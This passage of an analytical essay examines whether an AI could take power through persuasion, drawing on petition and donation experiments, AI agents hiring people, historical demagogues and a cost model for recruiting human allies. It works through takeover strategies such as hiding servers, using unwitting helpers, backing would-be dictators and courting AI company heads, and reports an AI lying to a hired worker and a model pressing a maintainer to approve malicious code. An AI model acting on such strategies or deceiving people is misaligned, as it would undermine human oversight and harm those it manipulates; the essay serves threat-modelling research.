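The corrections came straight after the false claims, while people were still in a paid study, and the correcting AI knew exactly what the first one had told them. Outside a study, a rival would usually have to find the same people and get them to listen, without knowing what an AI had told them in private. Its correction might also come too late if that AI had needed only one signature.

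Replying to an AI's persuasion also requires an AI that will argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every side uses the best systems, power may go to the companies that build them, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If all sides relied on the same misaligned model, the model itself might have that power. It could argue slightly better for the side that served its goals, and such a small difference would be hard to prove.

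## From agreement to action

An AI that has changed people's minds still has to get them to act. Acting usually requires more of people than agreeing does, but most persuasion experiments measure only opinions. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well AIs can get people to act.

### Signing and giving

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments on 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked with an AI about a real petition, for example to protect trees or to change how Britain elects its parliament. The AI tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest talked with an AI about a neutral subject. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign.

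Talking to the AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people could give the campaign any part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and the AI raised the average gift by 8p, or by 12p among people with bonuses of £2 or £4. Participants could also earn money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, but when the petition on child poverty was excluded, this effect could not be distinguished from zero.

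The AI did better at raising money in the fourth study of Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AIs and expert persuaders. In this study, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised £824,297 for this charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

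Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers raised it by 6.6, or about 21p and 7p per person. The AI outperformed the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give, by 6 percentage points. Larger gifts accounted for more of the difference, as those who gave after talking to the AI gave about 13p more.

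The exercise lost money as fundraising. A typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in a canvasser's wages and £2 in payments to the participant. The comparison is unfair to real canvassers, who look for people who will give every month, but it shows how small the action was. The researchers call it low-stakes. Participants could lose at most £1, which they had only just received, and few people object to helping children.

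### What moves people to act

In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

With so few data points, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 in the first experiment or 0.7 in the second to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could exist. But the results for factual arguments also suggest little link between raising support and getting signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petitions almost three times as much as other instructions did, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the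 second, this strategy had the smallest effect on signing of the eight, at 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values to an explicit pledge produced 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

Facts can help get people to act. In the donation experiment, the AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a gift would achieve. Those facts concern the action, whereas the weakest strategy for getting signatures relied on facts about the issue.

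The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it won signatures mostly from existing supporters. Political campaigners use the term "mobilisation" for getting people who already agree to act.

Hardly anyone already wants an AI to take power, but an AI could look for causes that have supporters and would happen to help it, such as a campaign against a safety law. This would be much easier than converting people, but the supporters would give only the kinds of help they were willing to give their own cause. They might sign a petition against the law but object to hiding a server for the AI.

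### A ladder of requests

Requests can be ranked by what they cost the person who agrees.

| Request | Cost to the person | Evidence that AIs can persuade people to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change an opinion | Almost nothing | Many large experiments |
| Sign a petition | A few minutes, a name and an email address | Two experiments, with 13 and 20 extra signers per 100 people |
| Give away part of a bonus | At most £4 | Two experiments, with gifts up by 5 and 21 per cent of the bonus |
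| Risk a job | Income and reputation | Individual cases |
| Commit a crime | Possibly prison | Individual cases |
| Commit violence | Possibly prison or death | Individual cases |

These experiments measured an AI's influence only at stakes of up to £4, and a salary of £40,000 is 10,000 times as much. They don't show how fast that influence shrinks as the stakes rise, and researchers could not reasonably test this by having an AI ask people to commit real crimes.

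Individual cases show what can happen, but not how often. Blake Lemoine risked his job at Google for a chatbot and was fired. In the British test of July 2026, Anthropic's model pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when the police arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had committed the crime. Chail was mentally ill and had brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is closer to mobilising someone who already wanted to act than to changing someone's mind. An AI that needed a particular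 person to do something violent could not count on that person being in such a state.

An AI might try to lead someone towards more serious actions by asking for a little more each time. The strategy of leading people towards a pledge did this within a single conversation that ended in a signature, and it worked about as well as most of the other strategies. Nobody has tested whether months of growing requests could take an ordinary person from a signature to a crime.

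### Whether words have a limit

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that words cannot persuade people to do certain things. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

They are very probably right, but this is a claim about an extreme power. People who argue about whether AI could be superhumanly persuasive often have quite different abilities in mind. From weakest to strongest, an AI might be able to:

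1. persuade people about as well as a good salesman does;
2. inspire devotion as the most charismatic leaders have;
3. do the same with millions of people at once, with a different appeal for each;
4. get people to act far out of character, by means that nobody understands;
5. make anyone do anything that their body is capable of.

Caplan's example comes last on this list. Perhaps, for any action, there is some sequence of sounds that would make a given person do it. But an AI would have to find the right sequence for that person, knowing little more than what they had typed. Hypnosis, the closest people have come to this, seems to need a willing subject and does not make people harm themselves.

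AIs already beat professional canvassers in text conversations, at least when the request is small. The main disagreement is about whether an AI could win a great following, as charismatic leaders do. No remarkable salesman, preacher or cult leader can win over everybody, but most people would probably fall for one of them. An AI that could imitate them all, and pick the right one for each listener, would therefore appeal to more people than any single human. On the other hand, the leaders who won great followings also had favourable circumstances, which an AI can't create by talking well.

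A better reply to Caplan is that a takeover may require only modest actions, from people who see nothing wrong with them. Suppose an AI is trying to set up its own data centre. One person signs a lease, an electrician connects the power, a supplier ships the chips and a guard watches the door. None of them has to be devoted to the AI or even know it exists. They don't need to trust it much either, because as far as they can tell they have little to lose. Krook points out that criminal law has long recognised the "innocent agent", who carries out part of a crime without knowing it.

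This reply is correct about how little each person has to believe, but dividing the work makes other parts of the plan harder. The AI has to make every piece look harmless, which is impossible for some pieces, such as an order to open a weapons store. Banks and suppliers may also ask who is paying and what for. And people mostly do harmless work for money. The electrician connects the power because somebody is paying for it, and an argument about the future of intelligence would not be a good substitute for payment.

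### Who is able to act

What a supporter can do for an AI depends on their authority to give orders or sign documents, and on their access to places, machines and passwords. It also depends on their skill, their money, and whether they belong to an organisation that will act with them.

In the same interview, Caplan makes the related point that an AI could give flawless instructions for building a nuclear bomb, and still nobody could build one in their home town, because the town doesn't have the materials. In economists' terms, the inputs are poor substitutes for one another. Doubling the number of workers does not let a factory build cars from half as much steel. Likewise, if a plan needs 100 supporters and one working chip factory, a million supporters without a factory are no better than 100.

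Wiblin discussed Karnofsky's argument that AIs could copy themselves until they far outnumbered people. Extra copies would allow more conversations in which to persuade people, but wouldn't increase the number of listeners who run a chip factory.

An AI could therefore look for many ordinary supporters or for a few people in powerful positions. Ordinary supporters are easier to find, and the AI can fail to persuade most people and still gain many. If it persuades 5 per cent of a million people, it gets 50,000 supporters, and it hardly matters which ones. They can vote, protest, give money and object if someone proposes to shut the AI down. They can also elect a friendly politician, which is the main way for a large group of supporters to gain authority, but 50,000 votes spread across a large country will decide few elections.

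With office-holders, failures are much more costly. Suppose a plan needs *k* particular people, and each independently agrees with probability *p*. The chance that all of them agree is *p*^*k*. If *p* is one half and *k* is five, that is about 3 per cent. If the AI can find *n* people able to fill each role, the chance rises to

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*,

which is 51 per cent when there are three candidates for every role. Real officials do not decide independently. One who agrees might bring others along, and one who refuses might warn them.

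Office-holders are also better guarded, and more people try to influence them. A minister has staff who filter messages, security rules for handling them, and a great deal to lose. Lobbyists, party colleagues and foreign governments all want the same minister's support, so somebody will probably soon argue against whatever the AI says. And an office gives power only while other people go along with it. If a general orders troops to seize parliament on a chatbot's advice, they may refuse, and he may lose his command.

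The people in between are probably a better target. System administrators, purchasing managers and the volunteers who maintain widely used software have access to things an AI might want. They outnumber ministers and have fewer people protecting them. The maintainer in the British test was one of these people.

### The difficulty of directing allies

Once an AI has allies, it has to manage them. They will misunderstand instructions, fall ill, put things off and change their minds. If a plan has 50 steps and people carry out each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that every step goes right is about 8 per cent. But if the AI notices each failure and gives the step to someone else, it needs about 53 attempts on average to finish all 50. So an AI can tolerate unreliable allies if it can check their work.

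An AI without a body has difficulty checking people's work. It may have to rely on a photograph or report from the person it is checking. It could send a second person to look, but this takes more resources and gives one more person a chance to become suspicious.

Secrecy makes this worse, because people who don't know the purpose of their work can't tell when an instruction is mistaken and can't improvise when something unexpected happens. An electrician who thinks the building is an ordinary office may sensibly install too little power for a data centre. Allies who know the whole plan would do better work, but any of them could leak or betray it.

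Allies also have their own aims. In Karnofsky's account, people hold an AI's servers and land in their own names, which makes them the legal owners. An ally who realises this could sell the servers or demand a larger share of the profits for keeping quiet, and the AI could hardly sue. The danger is greatest with a human leader who recruits followers on the AI's behalf, because the followers may be loyal to that person instead. The AI could protect itself by dividing property and tasks among people who don't know each other, but it would then have more people to persuade and supervise.

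An AI has some advantages as a manager. It can talk to every ally at any hour, remember everything they have told it, and explain a task repeatedly without losing patience. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI about 15 points higher than the canvassers for helping them make concrete plans to act, though they may have rated it highly on everything because it had convinced them. These advantages should reduce misunderstanding and delay, but they do less to stop an ally who understands the plan from putting money ahead of it.

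### AIs that hire people

Paying people avoids some of these problems, because a worker can do a job without sharing the employer's aims. This is inducement rather than persuasion, and AIs have been able to do a simple form of it for several years. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls an early case from 2023, in which researchers had an AI hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The offer of paid work got one worker's attention, but the worker asked whether the AI was a robot. The AI falsely replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. This removed the worker's doubts, and the worker solved the puzzle.

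Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes RentAHuman, a website launched on 1 February 2026 that lets AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. According to Semafor, one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. RentAHuman's own site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

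Many of these people have little to do. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public job posting on the site on 20 February and found only 303, though some offered hundreds of places. Those postings had drawn 50,953 applications. Ninety-nine of the postings came through automated channels, but a human may have been in charge of many of those. The site's data labelled the employer as human in all 99 cases, so workers couldn't reliably tell whether they were working for an AI.

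An AI therefore has no shortage of willing workers, but that doesn't mean it gets much done. Only 37 of the 303 jobs were marked complete, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place. The site was less than three weeks old then, so it may have improved since. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried to work there earned nothing.

The median pay offered was $25 per worker. Chen and colleagues offered strangers a gift card to start a conversation, which cost $2.64 per conversation. If such conversations worked as well as those in the petition experiments, each extra signature would cost between $13 and $21. An AI could therefore pay someone to run an errand for roughly what it would cost to persuade a stranger to sign a petition. A popular chatbot could get the signature for well under a dollar because it wouldn't need to recruit anyone,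 but the signature would still be less useful than the errand for most of what a takeover involves.

Payment can also get people to work for an AI they don't trust. RentAHuman says it holds payments in escrow, meaning a third party keeps the money until the worker has finished, so the worker needs to trust the website but not the AI. A reward promised for after a takeover has no such guarantee.

All this requires money. As Krook notes, an AI agent can hire people on ordinary freelance sites only if a user gives it card details or a login. The money belongs to the user, who can see the bill and cancel the card. An escaped AI would have to earn or steal the money first. Payments also leave records, and a government that finds an account can freeze it. Cryptocurrency, which RentAHuman has used to pay workers, makes this harder.

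Marketplaces could also screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found postings asking for help with fraud or with impersonating people, and wrote seven simple rules to detect them. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, with one false alarm. They would probably do worse on new postings, because the researchers wrote them after sorting these 303 by hand. The rules also apply to each posting separately, so they would miss a plan split across postings that each look harmless.

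## Power won by speech in history

Experiments can't ask people to risk their lives for an AI, but many people in history have done so for a speaker. Ord relies on this when he says that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to get others to fight for them. If people usually gain power this way, small donations in a survey may be a poor measure of what people can be persuaded to do.

### Hume on why the many obey the few

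The best general argument for this view comes from the philosopher David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume found it surprising that a few people can govern everyone else so easily. The governed far outnumber their rulers, so they could always overpower them if they acted together. Hume concluded that they obey only because of what they believe.

Even tyrants with armies depend on opinion, Hume argued. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects about like animals, but he had nobody to force his own guards to protect him, so he had to lead them "like men, by their opinion". In a later essay, *Of the Original Contract*, Hume added that people are nearly equal in bodily strength, so nobody could have ruled them in the first place without their consent. By this reasoning, an AI's lack of bodily strength hardly matters, because a king's own strength doesn't matter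 much either.

If Hume is right, whoever can change enough people's beliefs can move power from one group to another without weapons. But the beliefs he had in mind are not easy to change by talking. They include the belief that the government is useful and the belief that it has a right to rule, which he thought came largely from people's attachment to the government they have always had. He also thought that a wise and good person would have little influence beyond a narrow circle without "a public character", meaning an official position. A clever chatbot with no such position would presumably have little influence either.

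An AI with a minor official role might do better. Hume observed that when a constitution gives even a small share of power to people who own a great deal of property, they can gradually increase that share, as the House of Commons did in England. This fits Harari's "AI bureaucrat" fairly well, except that the Commons was backed by the country's wealth, while the AI might own nothing.

The Roman guards also expected money. In 193 they murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, a rich senator who promised each of them 25,000 sesterces. Inducement won him the empire in a day, but the public despised him, the frontier legions backed other men, and he was dead within about nine weeks. His fall fits Hume's view that hope of reward can strengthen a ruler's authority over particular people but can't create authority over the public.

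### Savonarola and the unarmed prophets

Niccolò Machiavelli lived in Florence while a friar dominated the city by preaching, and he saw the friar fall from power. In *The Prince*, written in 1513, he argues that anyone who founds a new order makes enemies of all who did well under the old one. Those who might gain from the change defend it only half-heartedly, because people don't trust new things until they have tried them. He concludes that founders who have to ask for help fail, while those who can use force usually succeed. He adds that it is easy to persuade a people but hard to keep them persuaded, so a ruler must be able to compel them once they stop believing. The fading effects in the chatbot experiments fit his claim that persuasion is hard to sustain.

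His example of an unarmed prophet was Girolamo Savonarola, a Dominican friar. Savonarola's office was religious rather than political. The National Gallery's *Girolamo Savonarola* dates his appointment as prior of the convent of San Marco to 1491. According to History Today's *Girolamo Savonarola*, Florentines disliked his harsh voice and foreign accent during his first stay in the city. He won an audience after his return in 1490, when he developed a rough, dramatic style and warned them that God would soon scourge the Church and punish tyrants.

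In October 1494 King Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps with a reported 40,000 men and the latest siege guns. Florence's ruler, Piero de' Medici, panicked and surrendered the city's key fortresses, and the citizens drove him out. Many of them believed that the friar Savonarola's prophecies had come true. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* credits Savonarola with convincing Charles to spare the city and move on. But Charles also had other reasons to leave, since he was already on his way to conquer Naples and had extracted a huge payment from the Florentines.

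Savonarola then backed a new republic with a broadly based Great Council, which the leading families accepted under popular pressure. Once his supporters had a majority in the government, they used force, and anyone who criticised him in public could expect prison and torture. But he had no force of his own to use when his opponents held the majority.

Savonarola had promised that Florence would become richer and more powerful than ever. Instead the city failed to recover Pisa, the price of bread soared, plague returned and the pope threatened sanctions that would have ruined Florence's trade. In April 1498 a crowd waited hours for a trial by fire meant to show whether God was on his side, but the authorities called it off. A mob stormed his convent the next day. The government arrested him, then hanged him and burned his body in May.

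History Today argues that Savonarola fell because his prophecies failed, not because he lacked arms, as Machiavelli thought. Both explanations are probably right. People stopped believing in Savonarola when his prophecies failed, and he had no army to keep him in power without their support, as a king might have when high bread prices turn people against him.

Machiavelli's general rule is much weaker than his example. He says *all* armed prophets have conquered, but two of his four great founders, Romulus and Theseus, are figures of legend. Early Christianity spread for centuries without an army, though it did not govern anyone until emperors adopted it.

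Machiavelli says a prophet needs armed men, and Hume says armed men have to be won over. These views are more compatible than they seem, and together they suggest that an AI seeking power by speech should care more about what soldiers and police think than about what the public thinks.

### Lenin in 1917

Lenin came close to winning power by speech. In January 1917, in exile in Zurich, he told an audience of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Less than two months later, strikers and mutinous soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, brought down the tsar with almost no involvement from Lenin.

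To get home, Lenin had to cross Germany, which was at war with Russia and hoped he would make trouble there. The German government let him through by train. It also sent money to his party, the Bolsheviks, although historians disagree about how much arrived and whether it made much difference.

From April, Lenin talked several of his party's leaders in Petrograd into opposing the new Provisional Government, which they had been inclined to tolerate. The party's newspapers and speakers then promised peace to war-weary soldiers and land to peasants. Few of these people needed converting, because they already wanted these things and the government kept putting them off.

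Lenin spent most of the time between July and October in hiding, so he had to do much of his persuading by letter. In October he attended a secret meeting of the party's Central Committee, which voted ten to two for an armed uprising.

The uprising relied on sailors, armed workers, and soldiers from the city's garrison, many of whom feared the government would send them to the front. Some of the workers had got their weapons in September, when the government needed help against one of its own generals, Lavr Kornilov. Two days before the government fell, Leon Trotsky, who led the city's elected council of workers and soldiers, went to the Peter and Paul Fortress and talked its garrison into changing sides. This gave the Bolsheviks the fortress's guns and access to the arsenal next to it.

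Trotsky's speech at the fortress is a strong example of obtaining weapons by persuasion. He didn't own the fortress, and he didn't pay or threaten the men inside. But he led a body that the garrison already respected, and the men were tired of the government before he spoke.

The government fell just under seven months after Lenin's return. Keeping power took far more resources than winning it. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the election later that November, and when the new assembly met in January, they used armed men to close it. They then fought a civil war, for which they built an army of about five million.

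### Hitler before 1933

Hitler is the standard example of a man who talked his way to power. Selb and Munzert (2018) checked this in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collecting records of 455 public appearances he made between March 1927 and March 1933, before audiences totalling at least 4.5 million. He campaigned far more than his rivals, and used loudspeakers and later an aircraft to reach more people. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to over 37 per cent in July 1932.

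The speeches and the votes rose together, but the speeches may not have caused the votes. Selb and Munzert therefore compared places that Hitler visited with places that he didn't:

1. They estimated how likely he was to visit each area, given its population, its earlier vote, the strength of the local party and the distance to the nearest airfield, among other things.
2. They matched each area he visited with one that he had been about equally likely to visit but hadn't. They left out neighbouring areas, because people there might have travelled to hear him.
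3. They compared how much the vote changed in each pair between one election and the next.

In most elections, the Nazis didn't gain more in the places Hitler visited, which suggests that his speeches didn't win many votes. Most of the estimated effects were less than one per cent of eligible voters, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Hindenburg had cut the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience reports a gain of one to two percentage points in the areas where Hitler held rallies, though he still lost the election.

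The study measures what a visit from Hitler added to his party's other activities, so it can't show that Nazi propaganda as a whole was useless. Selb and Munzert accept that the speeches may have helped to raise money and recruit members. The comparison would also miss any votes that a speech won across Germany through newspaper reports, but they think this unlikely because most of the press was hostile and local.

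Some of the effect may not have been persuasion. At the 1930 election, Hitler's visits lowered turnout by an estimated 2.4 percentage points compared with matched places he didn't visit, apparently losing the Communists votes. Selb and Munzert connect this with the organised violence that often accompanied Nazi events, which may have frightened opponents into staying home.

Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and by November 1932 his party's share had fallen to 33 per cent. He became chancellor in January 1933 because Hindenburg appointed him, after Franz von Papen and a few other conservative politicians had convinced the president that they could control Hitler. The persuasion that mattered most at the end took place in private among a handful of people, and Papen did much of it. But they would not have bothered with Hitler without his millions of voters and some 400,000 stormtroopers.

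Holding office also gave Hitler a better way to reach voters, through radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that while previous governments were broadcasting their own political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas that could receive it. The effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive election, in March 1933, when Hitler was chancellor and the broadcasts favored him. It had taken him more than 13 years in politics, including a failed coup, to get that access to radio.

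### A president and a shoemaker

In April 1961 a broadcast helped defeat an armed coup. Four retired generals had seized Algiers to stop the French president, Charles de Gaulle, from giving up Algeria. On the evening of 23 April he appeared on television and radio in his old uniform and forbade every soldier to obey the generals. Most of the French troops in Algeria were conscripts, and many had transistor radios. Large numbers refused to cooperate with the rebels, and officers who had been waiting to see who would win did not join the coup. It was over by early on 26 April.

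De Gaulle was asking the conscripts to stay out of a mutiny and go home, which most of them wanted to do anyway. Three months earlier, 75 per cent of voters had supported his Algerian policy in a referendum. He was also the lawful head of the armed forces, so a soldier who obeyed him was safe from punishment if the coup failed.

His broadcast also let each conscript know that the others had heard the same message, which is hard to do in private. Hume noted that a tyrant's power rests partly on "the presumed opinion of others". A soldier who disobeys will probably go to prison unless his whole barracks disobeys with him. A chatbot could talk privately with every conscript and still leave each one wondering whether he was the only one. It could tell him that the others agreed, but he would have to take its word for it.

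De Gaulle had also made a radio appeal in June 1940, when he spoke on the BBC from London and called on the French to keep fighting Germany. He was then only a junior minister in a government that had just fallen, and by the end of July only a few thousand people had joined him. He used much the same medium in 1961, but by then he was president.

Wilhelm Voigt was a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison. He held no public office and had no radio. In October 1906 he put on a second-hand captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in Berlin and ordered them to follow him. With about ten men he took a train to the nearby town of Köpenick, occupied the town hall, arrested the mayor and left with roughly 4,000 marks from the treasury. The police caught him ten days later. He said he had really wanted a passport, which that town hall did not issue.

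Voigt paid only for a uniform and some train tickets, and he gained command of armed men and control of a town hall. His case comes closest of these to power at almost no cost. His control lasted one afternoon and could not have lasted much longer, because the first real officer to question him would have ended it.

### Where the force came from

Every one of these speakers could produce words cheaply. They differed much more in the other things they needed.

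| Speaker | Channel | Why people listened | Time taken | People who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savonarola | The pulpit | Office of prior, and prophecies that seemed to come true | About 4 years of preaching | Citizens who expelled the Medici, and later the city government |
| Lenin | Newspapers, party speakers, letters | Promises of peace and land | 7 months after his return | Garrison soldiers, sailors and armed workers |
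| Hitler | Rallies, then radio once in office | Economic crisis and a growing party | More than 13 years | Voters, stormtroopers, and the politicians who appointed him |
| De Gaulle | National radio and television | The presidency and his wartime record | About 2 days | Conscripts and loyal officers |
| Voigt | Orders given in person | A captain's uniform | A few hours | About ten soldiers |

In most of these cases, speech redirected force that already existed. The tsar's government had raised and armed the Petrograd garrison, the French state had drafted the conscripts, and the Prussian army had trained soldiers to obey anyone in a captain's uniform. Savonarola's rise depended on an invasion that he didn't cause. Hitler fits less well, because he and his party raised the stormtroopers themselves and did much of the recruiting by talking. But he took the longest to gain power, and he still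 needed the existing state to give him control of its police.

Most of the speakers also had no force of their own at first. Lenin had no army in April 1917, and Voigt had no soldiers that morning. These cases are good evidence for part of the claim about AI, because they show that someone without weapons can gain command of them, sometimes very quickly.

Speech can win power this way only if there is already an armed force to redirect and its members are willing. The garrison didn't want to go to the front, the conscripts didn't want a mutiny, and Voigt's soldiers thought they were obeying an ordinary order. None of these speakers got armed men to do something the men saw as plainly against their own interests. An AI would have to find soldiers who shared its goals or hide those goals from them.

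### Backing a portfolio of human leaders

A human leader can offer soldiers things an AI can't, such as a face and a legal right to give orders. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* therefore suggests that an AI could help several ambitious people and give more help to those who make progress. If one of them took over a country, the AI could use that person to build whatever it needed, and later do without people altogether. The essay points out that twentieth-century dictators had enough power for this. Stalin, for example, could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb.

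The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, bargains disappear quickly because somebody buys them. Similarly, if talking were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would already be using it, and their rivals would have learned to stop them. A computer can be compromised suddenly, but society is harder to break into because people notice strange events and push back.

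The essay replies that this market has failed before, when a political genius met a crisis. Lenin got nowhere for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. The wait might be short, because AI could cause a crisis by putting many people out of work. An AI could also help destabilise a stable country, and according to the essay, much of Leninism is advice on how to do that.

The history of Hitler's speaking bans offers evidence both for and against persuasion as a route to power. After Hitler was released from prison, Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell and the party did badly in state elections, so the bans worked. Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927, partly because the party looked harmless. Rivals defend themselves against the threats they can see, so a patient AI might avoid looking like one.

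Germany's strategy in the First World War is a precedent for backing several movements at once. It tried to weaken its enemies by helping Irish rebels, Indian nationalists, Finnish volunteers and Russian revolutionaries. A shipment of rifles for Ireland was lost at sea, and the plots in India failed. Helping Lenin succeeded, since his government made peace on German terms in March 1918. But the plan required a state with money, rifles, ships and trains, and Germany did not control Lenin. By the autumn of 1918 his embassy in Berlin was paying for revolutionary propaganda against the government that had sent him home. Papen's attempt to use Hitler had much worse results.

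An AI would face the same problem. If it backs *n* people and each has an independent chance *s* of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If an AI helps a thousand people who each have a one in a thousand chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But if each is equally likely to expose the AI, the chance that at least one does so is also about 63 per cent. Helping many people is therefore a good bet only if each is much more likely to take power than to notice and expose the AI's help. The AI could hide by posing as an ordinary political adviser, a role chatbots already have for many people. The politicians would then have nothing to expose, but they also wouldn't know that they owed the AI anything.

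In the essay's simplest scenario, the AI needs to win over only one person. The essay argues that the obvious first target is the head of an AI company, because such people already expect AI to turn out well and tend to be fond of what they have made. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people, so whoever controlled the company could spy on a great many others. This is plausible, and it would leave the AI far fewer people to recruit. But a chief executive has a board, engineers and security staff who, like Hume's guards, would need some reason to go along. The claim that these executives would be easy to win over is also a guess about their characters.

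One reader of the essay made a different objection, that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and power might end up more evenly spread. That seems likely if rival AIs are about equally good and ordinary people can use them, but it would not hold if one company kept a much better system to itself.

Even if the essay is right, it doesn't support the claim that persuasion is the *cheapest* way to take power. Its author doesn't expect an AI to take power through human proxies, because there are probably "far quicker paths".

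### The speakers who failed

People remember the five men in the table because each achieved something remarkable at least once. Many revolutionaries wrote pamphlets in exile, as Lenin did, but died there, and historians write less about them. A list of famous cases therefore makes talking one's way to power look easier than it is.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such men owed their success to more than luck, because most dictators had an unusually open desire for power and pursued it cleverly. Such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, so it must have helped them.

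This is sound, but we can infer very little from it about the odds of success. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, and one of those 10,000 ambitious people becomes dictator. The ambitious are then 10,000 times as likely to become dictator as the average person, yet 9,999 of them fail. Some of their advantage may also come simply from trying, since people who don't want to be dictator rarely try.

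A fairer test is to compare the same speaker's results at different times. Hitler was already an experienced speaker in 1928, when his party got less than 3 per cent of the vote. Four years later it got more than twelve times that share. He may have improved, but the bigger change was that the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work. Selb and Munzert's study is similarly valuable because it counts the speeches that achieved nothing as well as those that people remember.

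An AI that backed many would-be leaders would also have to pay for the ones who failed. If backing each one cost a million dollars and one in a thousand succeeded, taking a country would cost a billion dollars on average, which is less than many governments spend on their armed forces every year. At one success in a million, it would cost a trillion. Nobody has counted the failures, so we can't tell from famous successes which rate is closer to the truth.

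## The full bill, and the comparison with hacking and weapons

An AI that goes looking for helpers has to pay for every conversation, including those that come to nothing. Many people won't change their minds. Of those who do, many won't act, and many of those willing to act won't be in a position to do anything useful. On average, then,

cost per useful ally = cost per conversation / (chance of persuading × chance of acting × chance of being able to act).

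### A worked budget

The first two figures come from Chen and colleagues. A conversation cost $2.64 in their gift card campaign. The chance of a lasting change of mind, 5 per cent, comes from their first survey experiment, and they assumed that it would also hold for the campaign's conversations. The other figures are guesses. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people an AI persuades will then do something risky for it, such as hiding a server, and suppose for the moment that anyone is able to do it. An ally then costs

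$2.64 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $5,280,

and the AI needs 2,000 conversations to find one.

A thousand allies would cost $5.28 million, which many companies could afford. But the AI would need 2 million conversations, and the same advert would produce only about 1.6 million, or 800 allies, if it reached half the adults in America. That total includes people who typed only one message, as does the $2.64 cost per conversation. Without them, it would be about 1.1 million. The AI would run out of people to advertise to before it spent the $5.28 million. It could advertise to the other half of the country, or in other countries, but it would use up those audiences in the same way.

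Most jobs in a takeover require a particular position or skill. If only one person in 1,000 has it, the cost of an ally rises a thousandfold, to $5.28 million. Reaching half of America's adults would then produce, on average, less than one such ally.

A popular chatbot doesn't have to advertise, so a conversation costs it about five cents, and the company that runs it pays.

| Who can do the job | Conversations per ally | Cost with adverts and gift cards | Cost with a ready-made audience |
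|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 2,000 | $5,280 | $100 |
| One person in 1,000 | 2 million | $5.28 million | $100,000 |

For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, 2 million conversations is one for every 600 users, so reach is no longer the main limit. Already having the audience makes each ally about 50 times cheaper to win. Persuading everyone instead of one person in 20 would make each ally only 20 times cheaper, although an AI that persuasive would presumably also get more people to act.

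### How much depends on the guesses

Nobody has measured how many people would take a serious risk for an AI, and this number affects the cost of an ally far more than the cost of the words does. The original $5,280 assumes that one persuaded person in 100 would act, and making the words free would lower it by only $100. If one in ten would act, an ally would cost $528. If only one in 100,000 would, the cost would be $5.28 million, even if anyone could do the job.

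Even the 5 per cent figure is doubtful here, because it comes from conversations about college tuition. An AI asking people to hide a server might persuade a much smaller share of them, or a larger one if it found a better argument than anyone has made about tuition.

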